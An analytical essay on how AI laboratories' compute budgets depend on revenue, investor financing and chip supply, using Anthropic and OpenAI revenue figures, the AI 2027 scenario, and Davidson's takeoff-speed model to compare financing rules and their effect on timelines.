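Anthropic's contracts would be impossible in a model that finances compute from last year's revenue. The company booked $35 billion in revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 and has to pay twice that in the next twelve. Past revenue provides some of the reserves and is evidence about future sales, but it doesn't determine how much compute the company orders.

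Expected revenue explains the order better. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue in the year to September 2027, 3.5 times as much as the year before. These expectations seem to follow current sales closely. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026. They were about six times annualised revenue on both dates, although two observations are too few to establish a stable rule.

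Investors' valuations matter because they determine how large a mistake the laboratory can survive. A modeller could combine expected revenue and valuations by setting next year's compute to the lesser of

θ × expected revenue

and

revenue in a bad year − other costs + reserves + money it could still raise in that year

where θ is the amount of compute the laboratory wants per dollar of expected sales. In the invented laboratory, θ is 0.5 and expected revenue is the $200 billion of the middle case, so the first limit is $100 billion. With reserves of $10 billion and no new finance, the second limit is $70 billion. If investors would still value the firm at five times its revenue in the bad year, it could sell 5% of itself for $25 billion, and the second limit would rise to $95 billion. The laboratory could then order 36% more compute with the same past revenue and the same forecast.

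The model also has to include a delay between higher sales and new compute. When sales exceed the forecast, the laboratory can place larger orders at once, but most of the new capacity arrives one or two years later. Until then, serving the extra customers takes compute away from research. A modeller who ignores the delay could wrongly conclude from one good year that revenue reduces research spending.

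## Fitting compute budgets to observed revenue growth

A laboratory that orders compute a year or two ahead has to forecast its revenue, and so does anyone who models its budget. The obvious method is to fit a growth rate to past revenue and extend it. For the two leading laboratories, the forecast depends heavily on which quarters the fit includes.

### The revenue series

The Anthropic figures below come from its prospectus and the November amendment, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). OpenAI publishes no accounts, so its column combines a rounded 2023 figure from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), the 2024 figure from Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează* (2025), the audited total for 2025, and quarterly figures calculated from growth rates in Business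 Today. The numbers in brackets are annualized quarterly growth rates.

| Period | Anthropic revenue | Growth | OpenAI revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.041bn | – | About $1bn | – |
| 2024 | $0.386bn | 9.4x | $3.7bn | 3.7x |
| 2025 | $4.585bn | 11.9x | $13.1bn | 3.5x |
| Q2 2025 | $0.787bn | 2.09x (19x) | – | – |
| Q3 2025 | $1.382bn | 1.76x (9.5x) | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.040bn | 1.48x (4.7x) | – | – |
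| Q1 2026 | $4.731bn | 2.32x (29x) | About $5.7bn | – |
| Q2 2026 | $11.555bn | 2.44x (36x) | About $6.7bn | 1.18x (1.9x) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.956bn | 1.47x (4.6x) | $10bn | 1.5x (5x) |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.242bn | 13.1x on a year earlier | About $22bn | – |

Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 36x in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.6x in the third. Annualising raises each quarter's growth factor to the fourth power, so a 1.7-fold difference between the two quarters becomes a nearly eightfold difference in the yearly rate.

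A modeller who expected the second quarter's growth to continue would have forecast $28.2 billion for the third quarter, 66% too high. The same method at the start of the year would have given $3.0 billion for the first quarter, 36% too low. A steady growth rate fitted to all six quarters from the start of 2025 gives $18.7 billion for the third quarter, only 10% too high. With the third quarter included, the fitted rate is 13x a year, not far above the growth in the annual figures.

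A long fit takes several quarters to show a real slowdown. Monthly data don't solve this problem, because they swing even more. Financial Express' *Can Anthropic really hit $200 bn in revenue by 2028?* (2026) puts Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. It was $71 billion two months later, a pace of at most 1.7x a year, and then rose to $81 billion during October, a pace of nearly 5x a year.

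Some of the third-quarter slowdown has identifiable causes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*, Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, were using more of their own AI tools. Anthropic also cut back sales to developers who train other models on Claude's output, which had brought in 5% to 7% of revenue. Assuming Anthropic lost all of that business, about $0.7 billion a quarter, adding it back along with the $0.6 billion that the company attributes to price cuts would raise revenue growth to 1.58x for the quarter. That is an annual rate of 6.2x, still far below the spring pace.

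Understanding AI calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. Demand might be close to saturation or about to resume its earlier growth. A chip shortage makes it harder to tell which, because Anthropic can't book revenue for work it lacks the capacity to do. In a quarter when chips are short, a fit to revenue partly measures how fast suppliers delivered data centres, so using that fit to predict compute is circular.

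### Cloud sales and OpenAI's $20 billion correction

Anthropic includes sales through cloud companies in full in its revenue, whereas OpenAI leaves them out of its annualised revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, which relays a Financial Times report.

If Anthropic did the same, its September run rate would be about $37 billion instead of $71 billion, assuming that 48% of its sales still came through cloud marketplaces. Its growth would also be lower, because the marketplaces' share was 11% three years earlier. Revenue that grew 10x a year on Anthropic's method would have grown about 8.4x a year without marketplace sales.

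This difference contributed to a large error about OpenAI. In late September 2026, news reports put its annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion. In October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was close to $50 billion at the end of September. There are two explanations for the gap:

- Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) describes a mistake in the calculation. Investors started from an estimate of $40 billion for August. When OpenAI told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they added 70% to that figure and got $68 billion.
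- A person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the $68 billion counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Asianet Newsable likewise reports that investors had "grossed up" the August figure.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, reported in November, was $10 billion. This helps to decide between the two figures for its revenue pace in September, $68 billion and $50 billion a year. If the pace was $68 billion, September brought in $5.7 billion, and July and August averaged a pace of $26 billion a year, slightly below the second quarter's. If it was $50 billion, September brought in $4.2 billion, and July and August averaged a pace of $35 billion a year, which is believable. So $50 billion is the right figure for revenue that OpenAI books.

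If growth was steady through the quarter, OpenAI's revenue pace in August was about $39 billion, excluding partner sales. The August estimate may therefore have been nearly right by OpenAI's own method. The investors' main mistake was probably applying the 70% growth from the wrong date. A pace that reaches $50 billion after growing 70% must have started at about $29 billion, which is close to the second-quarter pace.

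How much such an error matters depends on what the revenue figure is for. If it limits the compute budget, the modeller needs the money a laboratory has left after paying its partners, and overstating that by $20 billion would let the model buy chips the laboratory can't afford. If revenue is used to estimate how capable the models are, gross sales are better because they include everything customers pay. An error of a third also matters less for this purpose, because the estimate depends only on the logarithm of revenue. At 6x a year, the difference between $50 billion and $68 billion is about two months of growth. If the modeller is comparing revenue with a published scenario to see whether it is on schedule, the definition should match the one the scenario's author used.

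### A revenue anchor for automated coding

The AI Futures Project uses revenue as a sign of capability. In August 2026 it added a "revenue anchor" to its AI timelines model to help predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model previously based this prediction on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It now combines those measurements with revenue and with estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers, and the speedup estimates get the most weight.

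The revenue method has four steps:

1. Fit an exponential curve that relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). So far, revenue has grown 10x for every 15 points.
2. Adjust for the future. The index is at 161 in the model and rises 15 points a year, so the historical relation implies revenue growth of 10x a year. The forecasters expect this to slow soon and set current growth at 5x to 7x a year.
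3. Guess how much revenue the leading company would have when it had just built an Automated Coder.
4. Extend the curve to that revenue, read off the ECI score, and convert it to effective compute. The model then calculates when a laboratory will have that much.

The third step is the least certain. A comment under *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) suggests checking whether revenue from AI coding is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. If, hypothetically, 30 million engineers earned an average of $50,000, that threshold would be $1.5 trillion. The table starts from Anthropic's $65 billion run rate at the end of July 2026 and shows how long revenue would take to reach this threshold and two others if the index keeps rising by 15 points a year.

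| Revenue at which coding is automated | 10x per 15 points | 7x per 15 points | 5x per 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn | 0.9 years | 1.0 years | 1.3 years |
| $1.5tn | 1.4 years | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| $5tn | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 2.7 years |

A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only 1.0 to 1.4 years as long as revenue keeps growing several-fold each year, so the method is less arbitrary than it sounds while that growth lasts.

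In this method, revenue depends on ECI rather than directly on time, so anything that slows or speeds up progress changes the date. If a shortage of data centres slowed progress to 10 points a year, every time in the table would be 50% longer. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten them.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on other things, such as the share of compute that serves customers and the margin on serving them, but it accounts for these only through its choice of numbers. To its surprise, all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. That is mildly reassuring, but the methods aren't fully independent, because each produces an amount of effective compute and converts it to a date using the same assumptions about how fast compute and algorithms will improve.

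### Revenue that buys no compute

The revenue anchor sets the date of a capability but does not affect the compute budget. In the AI Futures Model, compute follows an input series that the forecasters set in advance, so the budget follows a trend rule like Cotra's. Research automation can speed up the growth of effective compute, but only by improving algorithms. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, notes that the input series had not changed since December 2025 and that he had become more optimistic about AI capital expenditure since then. He adjusted his own forecast by hand to account for this, much as Cotra did after share prices fell in 2022.

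Suppose Anthropic's revenue had doubled overnight to $130 billion with no change in its AI models. With a threshold of $1.5 trillion and growth of 5x per 15 points, the anchor would put the Automated Coder about five months earlier, because the company would seem closer to the threshold. But the simulated lab would have no more chips than before. Under a revenue-financed rule, the extra sales would pay for more compute, and the lab's AI models would improve faster. To include that effect, a modeller has to add an equation for spending.

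Forecasters who use revenue to estimate when AI will reach certain capabilities don't necessarily claim to be good at predicting revenue. When a reader asked one such group in the spring what OpenAI and Anthropic would be earning by the end of 2026, the group replied that it had thought about the question but had no confident answer.

### The revenue and compute path in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that some of the same forecasters published in April 2025, does include a yearly budget for its leading AI company. Dean wrote the compute forecast behind it. The last row below is revenue minus compute cost, before staff and other costs.

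| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1bn | $4bn | $14bn | $45bn | $140bn |
| Compute cost | $1.8bn | $6bn | $16bn | $40bn | $100bn |
| Left after compute | −$0.8bn | −$2bn | −$2bn | $5bn | $40bn |

Dean worked out the cost from the supply of chips. Limits on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, two of the harder parts of making an AI chip, hold production growth to about 1.65x a year, while chips become 1.35x more efficient each year. The world's stock of AI compute therefore grows 2.25x a year. The leading company's share of that stock grows 1.5x a year, so its compute grows 3.4x. Because computation also gets cheaper, the company's spending grows about 2.4x a year.

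Dean projected revenue by extending OpenAI's growth in 2023 and 2024 and assuming that it would slow gradually. The forecasting company FutureSearch supported the result with a separate analysis of how quickly other companies had reached $100 billion in revenue. Revenue affects the compute path only through Dean's judgement about who gets the chips. For example, he projects that Meta's share of the world's compute will shrink because its mostly open-source models don't earn enough to justify building as fast as its rivals.

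The scenario nevertheless implies that funding for compute shifts from capital markets to revenue. Its leading company can't pay for its compute from sales until 2026, and by 2027 it has $40 billion left for other costs. That surplus is uncertain because another of Dean's tables has the company spending $120 billion on compute in 2027, which would leave only $20 billion.

Dean's figures for 2025 were very close for OpenAI, which had revenue of $13.1 billion and spent about $16.7 billion on compute. For 2026, the revenue forecast fits Anthropic and the compute forecast fits OpenAI. Anthropic will pass Dean's $45 billion of revenue if its fourth quarter matches its third, but at that rate it will spend about $29 billion on compute for the year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, but its revenue will be about $35 billion if it stays at September's pace. Dean's forecast of one company's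 revenue was good, but a modeller couldn't have learned from it that the company with the most revenue would spend far less on compute than its rival.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, changes that take nine months in the scenario would take a year, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This estimate is weak evidence about compute budgets. It combines many kinds of prediction, including AI's effect on software research and the public's interest in AI, and the latest version leaves out the compute predictions for late 2025 because they are old.

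### A rough estimate of the revenue elasticity

The ratio of 10x revenue to 15 ECI points also gives an estimate of ε, the revenue elasticity in the loop formula. In the AI Futures Model, 15 points are a year's progress. If effective compute grows 15x a year, the product of the usual estimates for spending, chips and algorithms, then revenue grows 10x while effective compute grows 15x:

ε = log 10 / log 15 ≈ 0.85

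If revenue grows more slowly, as the AI Futures Project expects, ε is 0.72 at 7x a year and 0.59 at 5x. Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, in which a tenfold rise in effective compute adds 15 points, raises all three estimates to 1.0, 0.85 and 0.70.

These values are almost certainly too high for the loop formula. At 0.85, with chips and algorithms improving 4x a year, revenue would eventually grow more than 2,500x a year. The estimate is too high because it credits all revenue growth to better models, but customers take time to adopt AI and would have bought more each year even if the models had stayed the same. Effective compute rose during the same years, so a simple fit can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of gradual adoption.

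The bias is easy to calculate if the modeller is willing to guess how fast adoption alone would raise revenue. If revenue grows by a factor g in a year, adoption accounts for a factor h of it, and effective compute grows by a factor G, then

ε = log(g/h) / log G

The table uses G = 15.

| Yearly revenue growth from adoption alone | ε if revenue grows 10x | ε if revenue grows 6x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.66 |
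| 2x | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3x | 0.44 | 0.26 |

Anthropic's net revenue retention gives some evidence on the size of h. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that it was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's total revenue grew 12-fold over a similar period, so new customers added a factor of roughly 1.4. Adoption must account for more than that, because it also includes existing customers extending Claude from one department to the whole company.

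Using only the leading company raises the estimate further, because some of Anthropic's growth came from taking business that OpenAI or others would have had. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.3x, from $4.1 billion in 2024 to $17.7 billion in 2025, which gives an ε of 0.54 before adjusting for adoption.

Other errors go the other way. When chips are scarce or prices fall, revenue understates what customers would have paid for better models, and customers may not yet have made full use of the latest ones. A value between 0.3 and 0.6 seems reasonable, but in the loop formula that range gives revenue growth anywhere from 1.8x to 8x a year.

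### The companies' own forecasts

A modeller could also use the laboratories' own forecasts, since they can see their contracts and order books. Their record is mixed.

| Date of report | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI: revenue above $12bn in 2025 | $13.1bn |
| October 2025 | Anthropic: annualised revenue of $20bn to $26bn in 2026 | $81bn in October 2026 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic: revenue of $70bn in 2028 | An annual pace of $68bn in Q3 2026 |
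| November 2025 | OpenAI: negative cash flow of $14bn in 2026 | Adjusted operating losses of $21bn in Q2 and Q3 alone |

The October forecast comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025), and the two November forecasts come from DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028'de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025). Anthropic had described $20 billion as its base case, so it underestimated its growth by a factor of four within about a year. OpenAI seems to be spending much faster than it had expected, although an operating loss isn't the same as negative cash flow.

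OpenAI's long-range revenue targets have become more ambitious. In June 2025 it was aiming for $125 billion in 2029, as Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch* reports, and by November for $100 billion by 2027. To meet the later target, revenue would have to nearly triple in a year, from about $35 billion in 2026.

Anthropic now forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to CNA's *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* (2026). From the third-quarter pace, that requires growth of only about 1.75x a year. A person at Anthropic's October investor meeting told Reuters that the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of 2026. From that run rate, it would need to grow less than 1.5x a year to meet the forecast.

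Anthropic therefore expects much slower growth than the 5x to 7x in the AI Futures Model. Companies have good reason to be cautious in forecasts that investors will hold them to, and Anthropic's previous forecasts were far too low. But Anthropic knows how much capacity it has ordered, and it can't sell more than that capacity will support.

### A compute budget for 2028

Suppose Anthropic's revenue in 2028 is $195 billion, the middle of its forecast. In the first half of 2026, its cash costs other than compute were about 40% of revenue. If that share stays the same and the company uses no outside money, it can spend 60% of its revenue, or $117 billion, on compute of all kinds. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports a "compute margin" of more than 40% in the third quarter, meaning all compute cost less than 60% of revenue.

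The gross margin determines how much of that compute is left for research:

| Gross margin | Serving customers | Research compute | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $29bn | $88bn | $117bn |
| 65% | $68bn | $49bn | $117bn |

If the gross margin fell to 65% because serving customers took more compute, Anthropic would buy the same number of chips, but its research budget would fall by 44%. A modeller therefore needs the gross margin to estimate how fast the models improve, but not to estimate how many data centres revenue can support.

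The $117 billion total happens to equal Anthropic's average yearly compute commitments from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue forecast and contracts are therefore consistent with it paying for its compute from sales by 2028.

Fitting past compute spending to revenue gives a lower figure. From the first quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 45-fold and its compute costs about 10.5-fold, so each 1% rise in revenue came with a rise of about 0.62% in compute spending. Extending that relation to $195 billion of revenue gives a compute budget of $76 billion, well below what the company has already promised to pay. The fit starts in a year when investors were paying much of the compute bill, so the shift away from investor money looks like a fall in the compute needed per dollar of revenue. The relation is also unstable. In the third quarter of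 2026, compute spending rose 1.5% for each 1% rise in revenue, partly because Anthropic had to rent expensive capacity at short notice.

The table extends Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to mid-2028 at several growth rates, assuming compute takes 60% of revenue. Faster growth soon produces budgets that the market couldn't support. The Tribune reports the prospectus's estimate that knowledge workers accounted for more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025.

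| Yearly growth | Annual revenue by mid-2028 | Share of $40tn | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.75x (company forecast) | $0.195tn | 0.5% | $0.12tn |
| 4.6x (third quarter) | $1.2tn | 3% | $0.7tn |
| 13x (seven-quarter fit) | $8.3tn | 21% | $5tn |
| 36x (second quarter) | $56tn | 140% | $34tn |

The growth rate from the second quarter clearly can't last, because Anthropic's revenue would exceed the value of all knowledge work within two years. The 13x rate is probably impossible too. Customers use AI partly because it costs less than the work it replaces. If they paid a fifth of what that work used to cost, $8.3 trillion of revenue would correspond to about $41 trillion of work, which is more than the estimated value of all knowledge work. That estimate is already generous, since Potlogea and Ho put the income of all the world's workers at around $50 trillion.

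At 4.6x growth a year and the same price, Anthropic would be doing work worth about $6 trillion, or 15% of the total. The supply of compute might rule that out, though the size of the market doesn't. The budget of $0.7 trillion is close to the $775 billion that five of the largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, and Dean expected world spending on AI data centres to be about $1 trillion in 2027. Anthropic has committed to about a sixth of the $0.7 trillion, and new data centres take one to three years to build, so it would have to order most of the rest by early 2027.

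## How the financing rule changes the pace of scale-up

A revenue forecast can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would hide the effect of the financing rule. The rules are easier to compare using a hypothetical lab with the same technology and customers under each rule.

### One laboratory, three budgets

In year 0 the laboratory has revenue of $2 billion, spends $0.4 billion on research compute, and has effective compute, E, of 1. Each year, better chips and algorithms quadruple the effective compute a dollar buys, so a is 4. Revenue is $2 billion × E^0.4, so the revenue elasticity, ε, is 0.4, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that seemed reasonable for real laboratories.

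The budgets differ as follows:

- Under the trend rule, research compute spending triples every year.
- Under the revenue rule, the laboratory spends half of the previous year's revenue.
- Under the capital-market rule, it also sells 7.5% of itself each year at 20 times the previous year's revenue. That brings in another 1.5 times revenue, so the budget is four times what the revenue rule would allow on the same sales. (Anthropic's flotation raised 1.73 times its annual revenue.)

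| Year | Trend: spending | Trend: E | Revenue: spending | Revenue: E | Capital market: spending | Capital market: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.4bn | 1 | $0.4bn | 1 | $0.4bn | 1 |
| 1 | $1.2bn | 12 | $1.0bn | 10 | $4.0bn | 40 |
| 2 | $3.6bn | 144 | $2.5bn | 102 | $17.5bn | 707 |
| 3 | $10.7bn | 1,730 | $6.3bn | 1,020 | $55bn | 8,900 |
| 4 | $32bn | 20,700 | $16bn | 10,300 | $152bn | 98,000 |
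| 5 | $96bn | 249,000 | $40bn | 104,000 | $397bn | 1,020,000 |

By year 5 the capital-market laboratory spends ten times as much as the revenue-financed one and has ten times the effective compute, but it is only about a year ahead. Effective compute reaches 10,000 after about 3.0 years under the capital-market rule, 3.7 years under the trend rule and 4.0 years under the revenue rule. Outside investors supply $469 billion over the five years to finance this lead.

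The trend rule would match the revenue rule if the modeller had chosen growth of 2.52x instead of 3x, so a few good years of data can't show which rule a laboratory follows. A drop in sales would show the difference. If rivals take half of the laboratory's sales in year 3, the trend budget for year 4 is still $32 billion, but the outside money it needs rises from $12 billion to $22 billion. The revenue budget falls from $16 billion to $8 billion. The capital-market budget falls from $152 billion to $76 billion if investors still pay 20 times revenue, which they probably wouldn't.

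### How much time outside money buys

The one-year lead follows from a short calculation. Let k be the factor by which outside money multiplies the budget at a given level of sales, and let x be the long-run ratio between the two laboratories' effective compute. The funded laboratory's revenue is then x^ε times as high, and its budget is k × x^ε times as high. Since both pay the same price for effective compute, the ratio of their budgets is also x:

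x = k × x^ε, so x = k^(1/(1 − ε))

Both laboratories' effective compute eventually grows by a^(1/(1 − ε)) a year. The lead in years is the time the slower laboratory needs to grow by a factor of x:

lead = ln x / ln(a^(1/(1 − ε))) = ln k / ln a

With k and a both at 4, the lead is one year.

The elasticity, ε, cancels out of the estimate of how much time outside money saves, because a strong revenue loop widens the gap in compute but also helps the laggard close it faster. This is useful because ε is the least certain number in the loop model. A modeller can estimate the time saved without knowing whether revenue will grow 1.8x or 8x a year.

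| Yearly gain in effective compute per dollar (a) | Lead if k = 2 | Lead if k = 4 | Lead if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (better chips only) | 2.6 years | 5.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 4x | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 1.7 years |
| 16x | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 100x | 0.15 years | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |

The lead builds up more slowly when the elasticity ε is higher. After n years of funding, the laboratory has reached a fraction 1 − εⁿ of its final lead. With an ε of 0.4, that is 60% after one year and 94% after three, compared with 40% and 78% with an ε of 0.6.

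The effect of a single injection fades just as fast. If investors quadruple the budget in year 1 and then leave, the laboratory is seven months ahead that year, three months the next and about five weeks in year 3.

All of this depends on assumptions that a real laboratory would break:

- The laboratory rents its compute for a year at a time. If it bought chips that lasted several years, a single injection would fade more slowly.
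- Algorithms improve at the same speed however much the laboratory spends on experiments.
- It can buy any amount of compute at the same price.
- Demand never runs out, so ε stays at 0.4.
- Investors provide the same multiple of revenue every year.

The assumption about algorithms probably matters most over a long period. If the richer laboratory's extra experiments raised *a* from 4 to 4.4, it would add 25 days a year to its one-year lead over its rival.

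### Investors who follow growth, and investors who look ahead

A multiple of revenue is unlikely to stay at 20 when growth slows. Suppose the capital-market laboratory has been growing steadily at 2.5x a year, and then a rival's product limits its revenue growth to 1.5x for one year. At a constant multiple, its budget would grow 1.5x the next year and its revenue would grow 2.0x. If the multiple instead falls in proportion to growth, to about 12, the budget rises only 4% and revenue grows 1.8x. Growth then recovers, because better chips and algorithms keep raising sales.

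Investors can also turn a small slowdown into a collapse. Let φ be the percentage change in the multiple for each 1% change in the yearly growth factor. Outside money pays for three quarters of this laboratory's budget, so a small disturbance dies out only if

0.75 × φ × ε < 1

At an ε of 0.4, φ has to be below 3.3. In the proportional example it is 1. But an investor who projects last year's growth over the next five years has a φ of 5, because the revenue expected at the end scales with the fifth power of the growth factor. With such investors, each swing in funding would be larger than the last, until the investors stopped buying shares or the laboratory fell back on its own revenue. A capital-market rule can therefore produce a less steady scale-up than a revenue rule, even when it provides a much larger average budget.

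Foresight would limit outside financing if investors cared only about ordinary sales. With a gross margin of 60%, the invented laboratory's outside money doesn't pay for itself through those sales. In year 1, the extra $3 billion of compute adds $3.7 billion of revenue but only $2.2 billion of gross profit. An investor who knew both curves would therefore stop at about 1.2 times the revenue-financed budget, which would put the laboratory seven weeks ahead.

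A much larger budget makes sense if there is a payoff beyond those sales, as in *GATE*, where the planner expects AI to do nearly all work eventually. Suppose this laboratory will earn a new kind of income once its effective compute reaches 100,000. With the capital-market budget, it gets there after four years instead of five. Over those four years it spends $203 billion more on compute and earns $108 billion more gross profit, so getting there a year early costs about $95 billion before interest. That is well worth paying if the new income is $1 trillion a year.

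But an investor with perfect foresight would spend late instead of spreading the money out. The laboratory could stay on the revenue rule for three years and then spend $155 billion in year 4, which reaches the same level at a net cost of about $67 billion. Early purchases are mostly wasted in this example because compute lasts only a year. *GATE*'s planner buys early because its chips last for years and rapid expansion is expensive. So whether foresight leads to early spending or a late surge depends on how long compute lasts and how quickly suppliers can expand.

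### When money raises prices

It is fairly reasonable to assume that a single laboratory can buy proportionally more compute with more money, since it can outbid its rivals. But if the supply of chips is fixed, its rivals lose whatever compute it gains. Outside finance then mainly changes which laboratory is ahead, and does much less to speed up the industry as a whole.

If each 1% rise in the number of chips bought raises their price by 1%, four times as much money buys twice as many chips, and the lead falls from a year to six months. Under *GATE*'s default cost formula, if the world is already adding half of its existing stock of chips each year, quadrupling the purchase budget for one year buys only 1.8 times as many. The lead is then about five months when a is 4.

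The model's optimal spending for 2025 was 58 times the actual capital expenditure of five large technology companies. By the same formula and from the same starting point, 58 times the money would buy only 4.4 times as many chips in the first year. Even if all the extra investment went into chips, effective compute would be about 13 months ahead. The effect would grow if the spending continued.

Davidson expects supply to be the main limit once companies and governments take AI's value seriously. In his example, someone who wanted to buy $100 billion of AI chips around 2022, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $10 billion a year, would have had to accept chips poorly suited to AI. To avoid counting price rises as growth, the *Takeoff speeds report* measures spending by the number of chips and workers it adds, so doubling salaries without adding staff counts as no increase. Davidson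 says in a footnote that he isn't sure whether this distorts the forecast of total computation.

Power supply has a similar effect, since paying twice as much for electricity doesn't get a laboratory a new power station in half the time. In the short run, extra spending shifts existing capacity between users more than it adds new capacity.

### An earlier date or a faster takeoff

A constant k shifts the whole path earlier without changing its eventual slope, so every milestone comes about a year sooner and the time between milestones hardly changes. The timing of the money has more effect on the speed of takeoff. Suppose takeoff in the invented laboratory starts when effective compute reaches 1,000 and ends at 10 million, the ten-thousandfold rise that is Davidson's best guess.

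| Outside money | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 3.0 | Year 7.0 | 4.0 years |
| From year 1 | Year 2.1 | Year 6.0 | 3.8 years |
| Only after takeoff starts | Year 3.0 | Year 6.0 | 3.0 years |

Takeoff ends at almost the same date with early or late funding. Early funding mainly makes takeoff start ten months sooner, so it lasts longer. These dates are only illustrative, because the budgets approach $1 trillion by year 6. The shortest takeoff in the table occurs when revenue finances compute until AI does valuable work, and investment then surges.

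Davidson makes the same argument about training runs. He imagines one company buying most of the output of Nvidia or the chip manufacturer TSMC for a year and using it for a run 100 times larger than any before it. If a hundredfold increase is enough to go from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, takeoff could be extremely fast. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a "sure-fire way" to avoid this is to scale up training before AI becomes very capable, so that there is no room left for such a jump.

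He estimated in 2022 that the largest training run could still grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold by using a larger share of the world's existing chips. He expected spending on the largest run to rise about 400-fold by 2030 and the world's computing capacity to rise about fivefold. That would use up a factor of 80 and leave room for roughly 10- to 100-fold growth.

Davidson also gives an argument against scaling up early. Large training runs might alert companies and governments to AI's value and bring advanced AI forward by many years, leaving less time for safety research and other preparations. He doesn't conclude that laboratories should scale up at once. One reason he cares about takeoff speed is that it affects how long researchers have to study systems that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. Early spending might lengthen that period but shorten the time before it begins.

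The argument that early spending uses up room for a later jump is strongest when the number of chips is fixed. But early spending also gives chip makers a reason to build factories, which allow larger training runs later. This restores some of the room, and the later jump could be just as large. A late rush of money also can't produce the steep rise in the last row of the table if data centres take two years to build. The effect of revenue finance on takeoff speed therefore depends on how much general-purpose or rival computing capacity a laboratory could take over when its revenue surges.

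Regardless of who pays for compute, a faster takeoff also means later full automation if the difficulty of full automation is held fixed. This is because in a slower takeoff, useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research for longer. In Davidson's model, settings that shorten takeoff by two years delay full automation by about three years.

### Published tests of spending assumptions

The clearest published comparison uses Cotra's trends. In her best guess, as the *Takeoff speeds report* presents it, spending, hardware price-performance and software each grow at about 28% a year, compounded continuously. Together they grow at 84% a year, so a combined ten-thousandfold rise takes 11 years. Once spending reaches its cap and grows only 3% a year, the same rise takes about 15 years.

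This four-year difference depends on slow progress in chips and software, for which Cotra's figures together imply an a of only about 1.75. If a is 4, the same fall in spending growth lengthens the ten-thousandfold rise from 5.5 years to 6.5. The superforecasters' low spending forecasts would probably also delay Cotra's median date by much less if her model used current estimates of algorithmic progress.

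Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes 10,000 simulations of Davidson's full model that vary the inputs together. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for AI that can do all cognitive work and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, if such AI arrives before 2100. *Monte Carlo analysis* puts the chance of full economic automation before 2100 at 89%. These results show the overall uncertainty but not how much of it comes from spending. A separate analysis ranks individual parameters, though Epoch AI calls it "superficial".

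Davidson's own comparison of takeoff with and without AI automation is more useful here, because without automation, human spending drives all the progress. Each row is a set of assumptions, and the figures are the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

| Scenario | With AI automation | Without AI automation |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
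| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Davidson concludes that automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast overall. The aggressive row shows that a fast takeoff doesn't always require this speedup. If full automation needs only a little more effective compute than partial automation, a rapid increase in human spending can provide it in under a year.

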